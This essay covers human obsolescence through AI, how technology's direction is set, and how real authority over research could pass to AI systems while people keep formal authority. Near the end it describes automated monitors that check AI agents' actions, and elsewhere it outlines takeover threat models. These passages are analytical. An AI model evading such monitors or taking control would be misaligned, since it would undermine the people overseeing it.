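# Human obsolescence and who sets the goals of technological progress

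## What it means for humans to become obsolete

Human obsolescence is the state in which people are no longer the most effective means to a society's goals. Machines have made particular groups of workers obsolete for centuries, as the power loom did to hand weavers and the digital computer did to clerks who did arithmetic. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make people obsolete more broadly because it applies to mental work in general, including research and invention. A society that hands its thinking to machines may also hand over the choice of what to invent next. It would then lose control of the goals of technological progress, which are the ends for which people fund, choose and adopt new technology.

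Philosophers, economists and AI researchers often mean different things by "obsolete". They may mean that a machine does a job better than a person, that nobody will pay a person to do it, that a government can safely ignore its citizens, or that AI decides where the world is heading. These claims need different evidence, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

### Danaher's definition

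John Danaher's *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* starts from the ordinary sense of "obsolete", which is no longer useful or used. A thing can only be useful relative to some goal or standard, so obsolescence is always relative to a goal. It is also comparative, meaning that it depends on what else is available. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor perfectly well, but it is obsolete because newer machines connect to everything around them and it does not.

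Danaher defines human obsolescence as a mismatch between a person's capacities and society's standards. A person can become obsolete without getting worse at anything. "Human computers", the people who once did calculations for scientists and armies, lost none of their skill when electronic machines arrived. But the machines raised the performance employers expected beyond what any person could match, and after that nobody had a reason to train a new generation. Danaher asks readers to take the word neutrally, as a description of the fit between capacities and standards rather than a judgment of what anyone's life is worth.

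He lists three ways a person can become obsolete. Their own capacities can decline through accident, illness or old age. Standards can change while the person stays the same, as they have for a Catholic priest in a country where the Church has lost its influence. Or rivals can improve, which is what made human computers obsolete.

AI can set off more than one of these at a time. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of how people come to depend on AI, cites a finding about endoscopists who had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks. Their rate of detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, fell 21% once the assistance was gone. Here a better rival seems to have weakened the doctors' capacities, though this is one finding in one specialty over a short period, and it leaves open whether the skill comes back. In Danaher's example of self-driving cars, a better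 rival changes standards. Suppose the cars turn out to be as safe as their makers claim and cheaper than human drivers, both of which he flags as big caveats. Employers would then drop their drivers, and the public might come to see driving by hand much as it now sees drink-driving. The standard for acceptable driving would have changed without the drivers getting any worse.

How much obsolescence harms a person depends on three things: the pace of change, the person's ability to retrain or find another calling, and society's ability to find other outlets for that person's abilities. Danaher takes the first two from the philosopher Robert Sparrow and suspects that society's adaptability matters most. Retraining takes years, so it protects people only if it takes longer than that for machines to be able to do the new job.

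### Actual or perceived, narrow or general

Danaher then classifies cases using two distinctions. Obsolescence is actual when someone's capacities demonstrably fall short of the standard, and perceived when the person, or others, believe that they do. It is narrow when it affects a few skills and general when it affects a broad range, conceivably all of them. He regards both distinctions as blurry. Together they give four categories, shown here with his verdicts and examples from his discussion.

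| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Uncertain | Plausible and coherent: the belief that old people have nothing to contribute |
| **Narrow** | Plausible, and has happened: the human computers | Plausible, and has happened: a skill that still has some use, but that people think useless and stop developing |

A person can experience two kinds of obsolescence at once. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes an engineer who dreads hearing the same question in his office whenever a problem stumps the team, which is why not just give it to Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. He does, and within minutes he has an impressive solution. He still has his job, but he has lost his standing as the person to ask, and he now feels interchangeable, perhaps obsolete. His obsolescence on problems of that kind may well be actual and narrow, while his feeling that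 he himself is obsolete is perceived and far more general. This is one man's account, but going from the first kind to the second is probably common.

The top left box of Danaher's table matters most for the future of the species, but he doubts that it describes anything possible. In his abstract he goes further and calls the concept incoherent. People could become generally obsolete only if they had a finite list of purposes that machines could finish, but they keep finding new things to do and new reasons for doing them. They also value some activities for the performance itself. Machines have long beaten everyone at chess, yet tournaments remain popular and players still work hard to improve. Danaher expects friendship and family life to last for the same reason.

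Danaher holds both that humans are strictly obsolete at chess and that the idea of obsolescence makes no sense for games. Both claims can be true, because whether people are obsolete depends on the goal. They are obsolete if the goal is to find the strongest move, but not if it is a contest between people, since a machine is not a rival in that contest.

Danaher concludes only that general obsolescence is "uncertain" because he sees some ways it could still happen. An accident can leave someone with no usable capacities, though new technology rarely causes this. People can lose out to other people even in pursuits they value for their own sake. And societies committed to the work ethic may fail to make room for people employers no longer want, so that some, whom Marxists call surplus populations, become generally obsolete in practice.

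That last worry seems the weightiest, and it shows a limit of the whole argument. Danaher explains how people could still have something to do, but not how they would keep a wage or a say in government. Human chess survives because enough people want to play and watch it, and there is no guarantee of similar demand for human accountancy. A society could be full of absorbing games and close friendships while machines did everything that its economy and government depended on. So even if Danaher is right about human purposes as a whole, general obsolescence remains a coherent possibility for the goals that a society pursues through work and government.

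### Cotra's "obsolescence regime"

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes a narrower idea. In her "obsolescence regime," people who do not rely on AI can no longer compete. A person can still be useful if AI does much of the thinking.

A farmer who refuses to use a tractor cannot compete either, but nobody calls farmers obsolete, because the tractor supplies force and the farmer still decides what to plant. AI supplies judgement, so a company director, general or minister who has to rely on it to keep up has less and less left to decide. In *What we're doing here*, Cotra describes the newsletter's subject as a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In *Is it time for a pause?*, she and the journalist Kelsey Piper use "obsolete" in an even stronger sense, calling for a halt before anyone trains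 a model able to "obsolete humans entirely".

Cotra has since proposed a way to measure how far a sector has gone. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence she imagines taking every person out of a sector and seeing how much output falls, then putting the people back and taking out the machines. Write H for the share of output lost without the people, and M for the share lost without the machines. She names three thresholds:

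- Adequacy: H falls below 100% for the first time, so the machines can produce something, however little, by themselves.
- Parity: M becomes larger than H, so losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: H becomes negative, so output would rise if the people left.

H and M need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Modern farming would lose all of its yield without people (H) and, by Cotra's guess, well over 90% without machinery (M). She argues that H has always been 100% in every major sector. Her model of supremacy is chess, where a computer alone wins the most games per dollar and a human partner adds cost without helping.

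Her scale shows more clearly than Danaher's table that machines can beat people at nearly every task in a sector while the sector still cannot run without people, if one remaining task holds up all the others. Many people could be obsolete at their own tasks years before a whole sector could do without them. Nobody will remove the people from a sector to test whether it can run without them. Cotra concedes that adequacy at AI research would be hard to spot when it first arrived, since no company would hand its research to machines that could only just manage it.

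### Four separate losses

Fears of human obsolescence involve at least four losses: people are outperformed, they are no longer needed as workers, the state no longer needs them, or they no longer choose the goals that society pursues. One of these losses does not have to lead to the next.

Farming shows that people can still be needed as workers after machines outperform them. No reaper with a scythe can match a combine harvester, but the harvester doesn't run without people. Jacobin's engineer is in a similar position, at least for now.

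People can also lose their value to employers but keep it for the state. Employers had no use for the unemployed of the 1930s, but within a decade armies were conscripting them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats the loss of economic value and the loss of military value as separate developments. It expects that in the long run only owners of intelligent machines and people with technologically enhanced minds will have a viable economic role. It also warns that AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers, which could happen before or after the economic change.

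Some writers argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by taxes on its citizens' work, has little incentive to represent them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes this claim but doubts that representation depends on paying taxes. He points to Mitt Romney's remarks, during the 2012 American presidential campaign, about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax but could still vote. His other reason is that he thinks ordinary people already have little effective influence.

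Pensioners still help to choose a state's goals, even though it can do without their labour and military service, because the law gives them a vote and they use it. But they live among workers whom the state needs, so their example doesn't show whether this right would last if nearly everyone were in their position.

People can also lose the ability to set society's goals while they are well provided for, or even while they still have work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that society could provide for everyone who lost a job to AI and still end up completely reliant on it, with no workable answer to each new problem except to rely on it more. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

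None of the four is extinction. Danaher notes that a person has to exist to count as obsolete. Cotra keeps extinction separate for a more practical reason, because AI systems that killed everyone would stop working too unless they could already run the power stations, mines and chip factories they depend on. She calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died, and in January 2026 she judged that AI clearly lacked the capabilities for this. Yet people easily move from one idea to the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of cause and effect, describes one chain shared by six speakers. It runs from AI matching people across broad domains, to people no longer having a necessary role, to AI reproducing and operating independently (or simply counting as the next stage of development), to AI taking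 over the dominant place on Earth, and each transition needs its own argument.

### History of the idea

The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule, holding "the real supremacy over the world". In 1965 the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good made a claim about performance instead. He reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and people would never need to invent anything again. Good thought at the time that human survival depended on building such a machine early. John Gray's *The human era is ending* (2023), which quotes both men, adds that by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines. In 2002 the political theorist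 Langdon Winner titled an essay "Are Humans Obsolete?". The open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause their work named four different fates when it warned of non-human minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

### What AI can do

For most of that history no machine came near the performance that Good described. In July 2025 the best AI model scored 84 points on a test of questions from many academic disciplines that combine text with images, against 88.6 for people. Matthias Scheutz reports these figures in *Are AI Machines Making Humans Obsolete?* (2025) and notes that AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and came second, behind one human, in a programming contest in Tokyo. He concluded that AI had overtaken people in many specialised domains but not in every domain, and that it was certainly not yet self-sufficient.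 These results are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field, and they come from exams and contests, where someone else has already chosen the problem.

Longer and messier work is a better guide to what employers might hand over to AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, in circulation by May 2026, covers very large software engineering (SWE) jobs. It gives an updated forecast of faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because fairly simple improvements to the software around a model could make it much more useful on such jobs. AI does well when its work can be checked, for example by running tests that a program passes or fails, but no comparable check exists for deciding which programs a society should want.

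Cotra's judgements show how quickly an assessment of AI can become outdated. In January 2026 she denied that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. She wrote that it could not run a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. On 5 March, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she published a post saying that she had underestimated AI capabilities again. In the post that set out her three thresholds, she judged that AI had not yet reached adequacy in AI research, which she thought would probably grind to a halt within weeks without people. She added that she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already passed that milestone.

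## How the goals of technological progress are set today

If AI research would still stop without people, as Cotra judged, then people still decide what to invent. It is harder to say which people, because several groups make decisions between the first idea and wide use, and none of them controls what the next group does.

### How ChatGPT reached the office

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A team at Google published the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Google could have kept the design to itself. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, that publishing it was not the most profitable choice.

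What researchers work on depends partly on what earns them recognition. In AI, they often earn it with a high score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that score what a person and an AI achieve together, in the hope that researchers will then build AI to work well with people.

Next, someone had to fund the work. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose wealthy donors pledged a billion dollars without expecting a return, though later investors such as Microsoft did expect one. The company went ahead with ChatGPT even though, according to Drago, most people who worked there did not believe the product would succeed. He traces today's boom in AI investment to that decision.

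Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) point out in *The Directions of Technical Change* that office workers often start using AI on their own initiative, so it can spread through a company that never decided to adopt it. Their model treats the tool as a coworker who needs supervision. A worker gains only if an hour spent supervising the tool gets more done than an hour of working by hand, and only if the tool does tasks the job needs more of. Near the point where a tool becomes worth using, a small improvement can make it useful for many more kinds of task. The model is theoretical and assumes that workers care only about output, but it explains how a technology can spread this way.

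No agency had to approve ChatGPT before its release, and regulators acted only afterward. Italy's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns in the spring of 2023 and allowed it back about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it.

Google, the donors or OpenAI could each have delayed ChatGPT, but none of them decided that offices around the world should start drafting their letters with AI. Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy, argues more generally in *On Technological Destiny* that humanity has no helmsman and that no "we" exists that could choose a destination. People who bought electric lamps, for example, were not choosing the changes that followed. When electric light replaced kerosene lamps, soot no longer stained the walls and people could paint them white. Factories no longer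 had to keep the machines that used the most power close to a steam engine. This change and better lighting made the assembly line possible and factory work less skilled.

### Directed technical change

Technology can develop in a particular direction even when nobody chooses it, because many inventors respond to the same prices. *Directed Technical Change* (2002), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, explains that inventors go where they expect the most profit, which depends on two forces. The price effect encourages inventions for use with scarce resources, because goods made with those resources are expensive, while the market size effect encourages inventions for use with abundant resources, because more people can use the invention.

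His framework also applies to AI. Imagine a software company that can build either an AI agent that answers customers' calls alone or a tool that helps human staff to answer them. Write R for the profit it expects from the agent divided by the profit it expects from the tool. Then:

R = P^(1/β) × S

Here S is the size of the market, measured as the amount of AI labour in use divided by the amount of human labour. P is the price of what AI labour produces divided by the price of what human labour produces. β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of a product's value that goes to labour, human or AI, rather than to the equipment it works with. Since β is below 1, the exponent is above 1, so profits change more than proportionally with prices.

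Now suppose that AI becomes cheaper to run, and companies respond by using four times as much AI labour for every hour of human labour. S rises fourfold. But whatever AI produces becomes plentiful and loses value, so P falls. Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. For a given stock of existing inventions, R changes in proportion to S^(1 − 1/σ), which gives these results:

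| When S rises fourfold | AI easily replaces people (σ = 2) | AI and people need each other (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Market size effect | × 4 | × 4 |
| Price effect | × 1/2 | × 1/16 |
| Relative profit, R | × 2 | × 1/4 |

If AI can easily take a worker's place, cheaper AI doubles the reward for building an agent that works alone, relative to a tool that helps human staff, and research shifts towards replacing workers. If the agent and the tool paid equally well to begin with, developers would favour the AI side until its stock of inventions had quadrupled relative to the human side, at which point the two would pay equally again. If AI and human labour instead depend on each other, cheaper AI makes human work the bottleneck and quadruples the relative reward for building the tool.

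The elasticity is fixed in this model, but it will probably change in practice. A chatbot belongs near the right-hand column if its every answer needs checking, and near the left if it can work unsupervised. So as AI becomes more reliable, the same fall in its price could start to push research in the opposite direction.

The model doesn't account for machines taking over tasks people used to do. Later work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo does, by dividing jobs into tasks. Automation displaces workers from existing tasks, while other inventions create new tasks that people do better than machines, which restores demand for their labour. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* reports their warning that too much innovation aimed at automation can hold down productivity growth as well as wages.

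### When profit points the wrong way

The most profitable direction is not necessarily one that people would choose together. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an industry in which each firm expects to win customers by automating more than its rivals. Because all the firms reason the same way, they expand equally and none gains market share, but the industry automates more than is efficient. Better AI increases the excess because it raises the amount of automation firms choose but not the efficient amount. The paper acknowledges that its welfare measure understates what people gain when prices fall, because it counts money and not goods.

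*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes a local market that could settle in either of two ways. If most firms keep their staff and give them AI tools, those workers have money to spend, and other firms can afford to keep their staff too. If many firms automate, wages and spending fall until the market is too small to support the remaining teams. Firms then automate to survive on fewer sales. AI that works better unattended can tip the market towards automation even while keeping staff is still viable. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how firms could produce a result that none of them wanted, but not how often this happens.

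In *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. Their longer paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that developers may invest too little in these technologies, partly because firms and developers have the wrong incentives and partly because past choices and a widespread ideology favour automation. Acemoglu wants governments to intervene, and the paper considers nine kinds of policy, including changes to the tax code and stronger antitrust enforcement. An MIT Sloan article about the paper observes that much of today's corporate AI adoption aims at automation, which seems to support the economists' concern.

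The economist Joshua Gans wants technology to leave people better off and more equal, but in *WTF is pro-worker AI* he complains that the paper he read on pro-worker AI did not make clear to him what the term means. He has a point. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work makes the nurses' skills more valuable and the doctor's less so, and the paper's definition does not settle whether such a tool is pro-worker. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up his critique and adds that millions of business decisions shape what technology does to jobs, whatever the federal government plans. That is true, but those decisions respond to taxes and subsidies, so a government that taxes wages more heavily than machines already influences them.

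### The dispute over determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. If it is right, changing incentives can at most delay that course. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, defends a strong version of this view. *The future of AI is already written*, by the company's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

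Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies without contact also came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find once it has the prerequisites.

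Proponents of full automation think it is the most efficient way to get work done. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They conclude that tools that only assist people will lose out in the long run, and that any country that refuses AI will fall far behind.

Drago's best counterexample also comes from Mexico. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. They had no draught animals, but people could have pushed carts. A sophisticated society may well have gone without the more efficient solution.

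The timing of language models is also hard to reconcile with strict determinism. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it just two years later. But the journalist Garrison Lovely points out in a 2025 Guardian essay, *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, that enough computing power for the earlier GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it. Nobody had used it for that purpose sooner because people did not know whether it was worth doing. The delay shortened once more people believed in the idea. The prerequisites seem to determine the earliest date for an invention, while the actual date depends on what people believe and pay for. A decade's delay can matter a great deal if society needs that time to prepare.

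Drago also asks why a company that thinks its product is inevitable works so hard to recruit people to build it. The question about motive is fair but doesn't refute the argument, since Barnett and colleagues openly say they want to hasten what they believe will happen anyway. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* warns of a more practical problem, that talk of inevitability gives governments an excuse not to act. Jan Kulveit, who writes about how AI could disempower people, objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the determinists treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. A civilisation that learned to act more deliberately could choose which of the possible technologies to develop.

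The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that people come to adjust their ends to fit the means they already have, which he called reverse adaptation. An organisation with a large technical system needs to keep it in use, so it looks for missions that suit the system and encourages demand for its output. For example, a space agency that has put people on the Moon has good reason to propose another destination, whether or not the public wants one. The historian Leo Marx, quoted in Schneider's *Shells and peripherals*, argued that once technology seems the most practical way to reach social goals, it "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations" and leaves citizens feeling politically powerless.

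Winner's argument can hold even if Mechanize's fails, because it does not require technology to follow a fixed course. People could choose freely at every step and still end up choosing whatever their machines do well. AI makes this a real danger because it does best on work that a computer can check. For example, a welfare office that relies on AI may come to care more about how many cases it closes, which is easy to count, than about whether it treats people fairly.

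The economist Jakub Growiec takes a middle position. He argues that the technology available at a given moment limits which decisions people can make but doesn't force any particular one, and that each new invention adds options. Because inventions build on one another gradually, technological progress can look predetermined from a distance. *Human agency at stake* discusses a similar view, in which determinism allows for historical accidents and diverging technological paths.

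Ball rejects central direction for a different reason from Mechanize's. He quotes Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, saying that "we are the decisionmakers" and should keep new technologies on a path that benefits Americans. He doubts that any official could have foreseen the white walls or the assembly line, and thinks people's dreams of the future differ too much for a government to impose one. But he thinks the future is still open. He argues that because nobody has set a destination, individuals can change the direction by building things and persuading others. He would have the state act as an umpire and build useful tools, such as a way for people to prove who they are online without revealing anything else.

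### Technologies that people restrained or redirected

Supersonic passenger flight shows that people do not always use what they can build. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at fares that few could afford, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. Donald Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban in June 2025. This history is weak evidence that people can resist a technology they badly want, because ordinary jets were slower but far cheaper and good enough for almost everyone.

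Barnett and colleagues also attribute the decline of American nuclear power to the availability of substitutes, since countries could burn coal or gas instead. They argue that the real test of their claim is a technology that has no substitute and brings quick, overwhelming advantages. Drago notes that this claim is much narrower than the one they started with.

Human cloning comes closer to meeting that test. Lovely notes in The Guardian that nobody has cloned a person, although it has been technically possible for over a decade, and that the only scientist to genetically engineer human beings went to prison for it. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their theory. This is a reasonable point about cloning,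 but it makes the theory hard to test, because they could say in hindsight that any technology people gave up was not advantageous enough. The theory would be more convincing if they named in advance a technology whose absence would count against it.

Nuclear weapons offer mixed evidence on whether states will forgo a technology that gives them a military advantage. Many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But Lovely cites the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it unclear when, or even whether, anyone would have built the bomb if the United States had not done so during the Second World War. Governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes, and the number of warheads is now less than a fifth of its 1986 peak. States have therefore given up an enormous military advantage, or declined to pursue it, but they have not eliminated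 the weapons, in large part because of rivalry between the states that have them.

Limits on a technology tend to fail when people can easily copy it. Catholic monarchs could not control the printing press, and smugglers carried designs for British industrial machinery abroad despite an export ban. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years, because the software had spread across the internet. Frontier AI is harder to copy in one respect, since training it takes huge numbers of chips from an industry with very few suppliers. But a trained model's files are as easy to copy as any other software.

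Governments have had more success when they paid for an alternative. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, and Drago describes how subsidies and investment supported them until they could. He wants similar backing for AI that assists workers. But such change is slow. Fossil fuels still supplied 82% of the world's energy when Lovely wrote, and assistive AI might not have decades to catch up. Drago warns that demand for it could collapse if too many of its customers lose their incomes first.

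Humans still set the goals of technological progress, but only in the sense that people, not AI, make each decision. Humanity as a whole has never chosen a direction. Those who fund research and run companies have far more influence over it than the public, which takes part mostly by buying things and voting. Lovely reports that in the few polls that asked, large majorities of Americans said they did not want superhuman AI. Companies are still trying to build it. The public has had more success when there was a specific decision to influence and an official with the power to make it. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it, and a court sent a scientist to prison for engineering babies.

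## How choices pass to AI systems while people keep formal authority

Congress could stop the American supersonic airliner because it had the right to refuse the money and enough members had formed their own view of the project. That right would have given Congress little control if its members had relied on the builders' judgment. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. A director who approves whatever her assistant proposes keeps her formal authority, but the assistant has most of the real authority. AI systems could acquire real authority in the same way, without any law or contract giving them the right to decide.

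### The superior and the assistant

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and an assistant choose one project from several. The projects look alike at first and some would do serious damage, so neither will choose without learning more. The superior learns enough to choose with probability E, and then she takes the project she prefers. The assistant learns enough with probability e. If only he has learned enough, he proposes the project he prefers, and she accepts because their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than doing nothing. He therefore effectively decides a share (1 − E)e of cases.

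Suppose a research director looks into most questions herself and has an average assistant. Some years later an AI does the assistant's job far better, and she has time to look into only one question in ten.

| | Director decides | Assistant in effect decides | Neither knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assistant (E = 0.8, e = 0.5) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| AI assistant (E = 0.1, e = 0.95) | 10% | about 86% | about 5% |

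The company's rules are the same in both rows. The director can still refuse any proposal, and every decision still carries her signature.

The model also explains why E would fall. Let B be the value to the director of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the assistant's favourite. She can expect αeB from his proposals if she learns nothing and gets B if she studies the question, so studying it is worth (1 − αe)B to her. With α = 0.9, that comes to 0.55B when the assistant is middling and 0.145B when he is excellent, a drop of almost three quarters. She would then be wasting her time if she studied the question as hard as before.

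In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy director can get better proposals because her assistant works harder at finding good projects when he expects her to leave him alone. An AI doesn't need this encouragement. The director also knows α, the degree to which her assistant's interests match her own, whereas people who delegate to an AI have to find that out, partly by examining its proposals. The less they examine them, the less likely they are to notice if α has dropped.

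### What AI does at each step of research

Research involves choosing a question, designing a way to answer it, carrying out the work, judging the results and deciding what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees take on more of these steps as their careers progress. New staff carry out a task that someone else has specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention.

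AI has gone furthest in carrying out the work. Anthropic reported that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. AI systems have also become good at repeating other people's research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, their scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later.

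OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Use is also uneven. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while those of the top tenth used more than $7,000, and Fortune (2026) reports that most researchers still use agents sparingly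 and hesitantly.

AI has a smaller but growing role in design. The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from January to July at every difficulty level the company reported, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Someone who corrects an agent halfway through a task still controls part of the design.

Judging results is harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, but they show that an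 agent can finish every visible part of a project and still produce something an expert would not accept. Someone who could not judge the work might have published it.

People are already short of time for such checks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company attributes this to Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If writing code takes 60% of a project and reviewing it takes 40%, then writing the code instantly would make the project only two and a half times as fast. Any further gain has to come from faster review, and the obvious way to speed up review is to have an AI do it.

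Anthropic already relies on AI to monitor its AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which only about 50 reach a person. This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, and researchers separately see the work they asked for. But no staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so automated systems now select the small part that people look at.

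There is less evidence about deciding what comes next. According to a gentic.news summary, Anthropic looked at points in research sessions where a person had chosen the next step, and found that the best model's suggestion was better than the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that holds up, researchers who always accepted the suggestion would do better on average than those who always relied on their own judgement, which would give researchers a strong reason to stop deciding. But someone had already settled what each session was for, which is a much bigger decision than choosing a good next step.

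People still make most of the decisions about which questions to pursue. They chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and OpenAI states that "people still set our research priorities". When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. But OpenAI measured this fraction in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. That measure could understate how much the agents' planning influences research, because advice to drop a project can fit in one line, while a program can run to thousands.

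### How much of AI research AI already leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an attempt to express as a single number how much of its AI research and development is automated. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% and had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

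Only AL5 requires the AI to find the problem itself, as well as devise a solution, test it and put it into use. So the 26% covers work in which a person still chose the task. The figure doesn't measure how well supervisors understood what they approved. If one team's supervisor questions every result and another's only glances at a summary, the index could still rate both teams AL4, even though real authority has passed to the AI only in the second team.

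The method also has weaknesses. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, the researchers sampled a fifth of the company's activity each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal documents, which may miss ideas that staff never wrote down. The company checked whether its staff had moved on to entirely new kinds of task since January, which would have made the AI's share misleading, and found no increase in such tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often its agents succeeded, so both companies rely partly on AI to measure how much they delegate to it.

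An outside assessment followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which METR also considers very uncertain, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR warned that its measure may overstate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

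The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports far higher estimates from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, Amdahl's law implies that a company whose researchers each work 12 times as fast might only double its speed.

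METR also found that people remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of the conclusions. In his summary, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but the pace could increase further.

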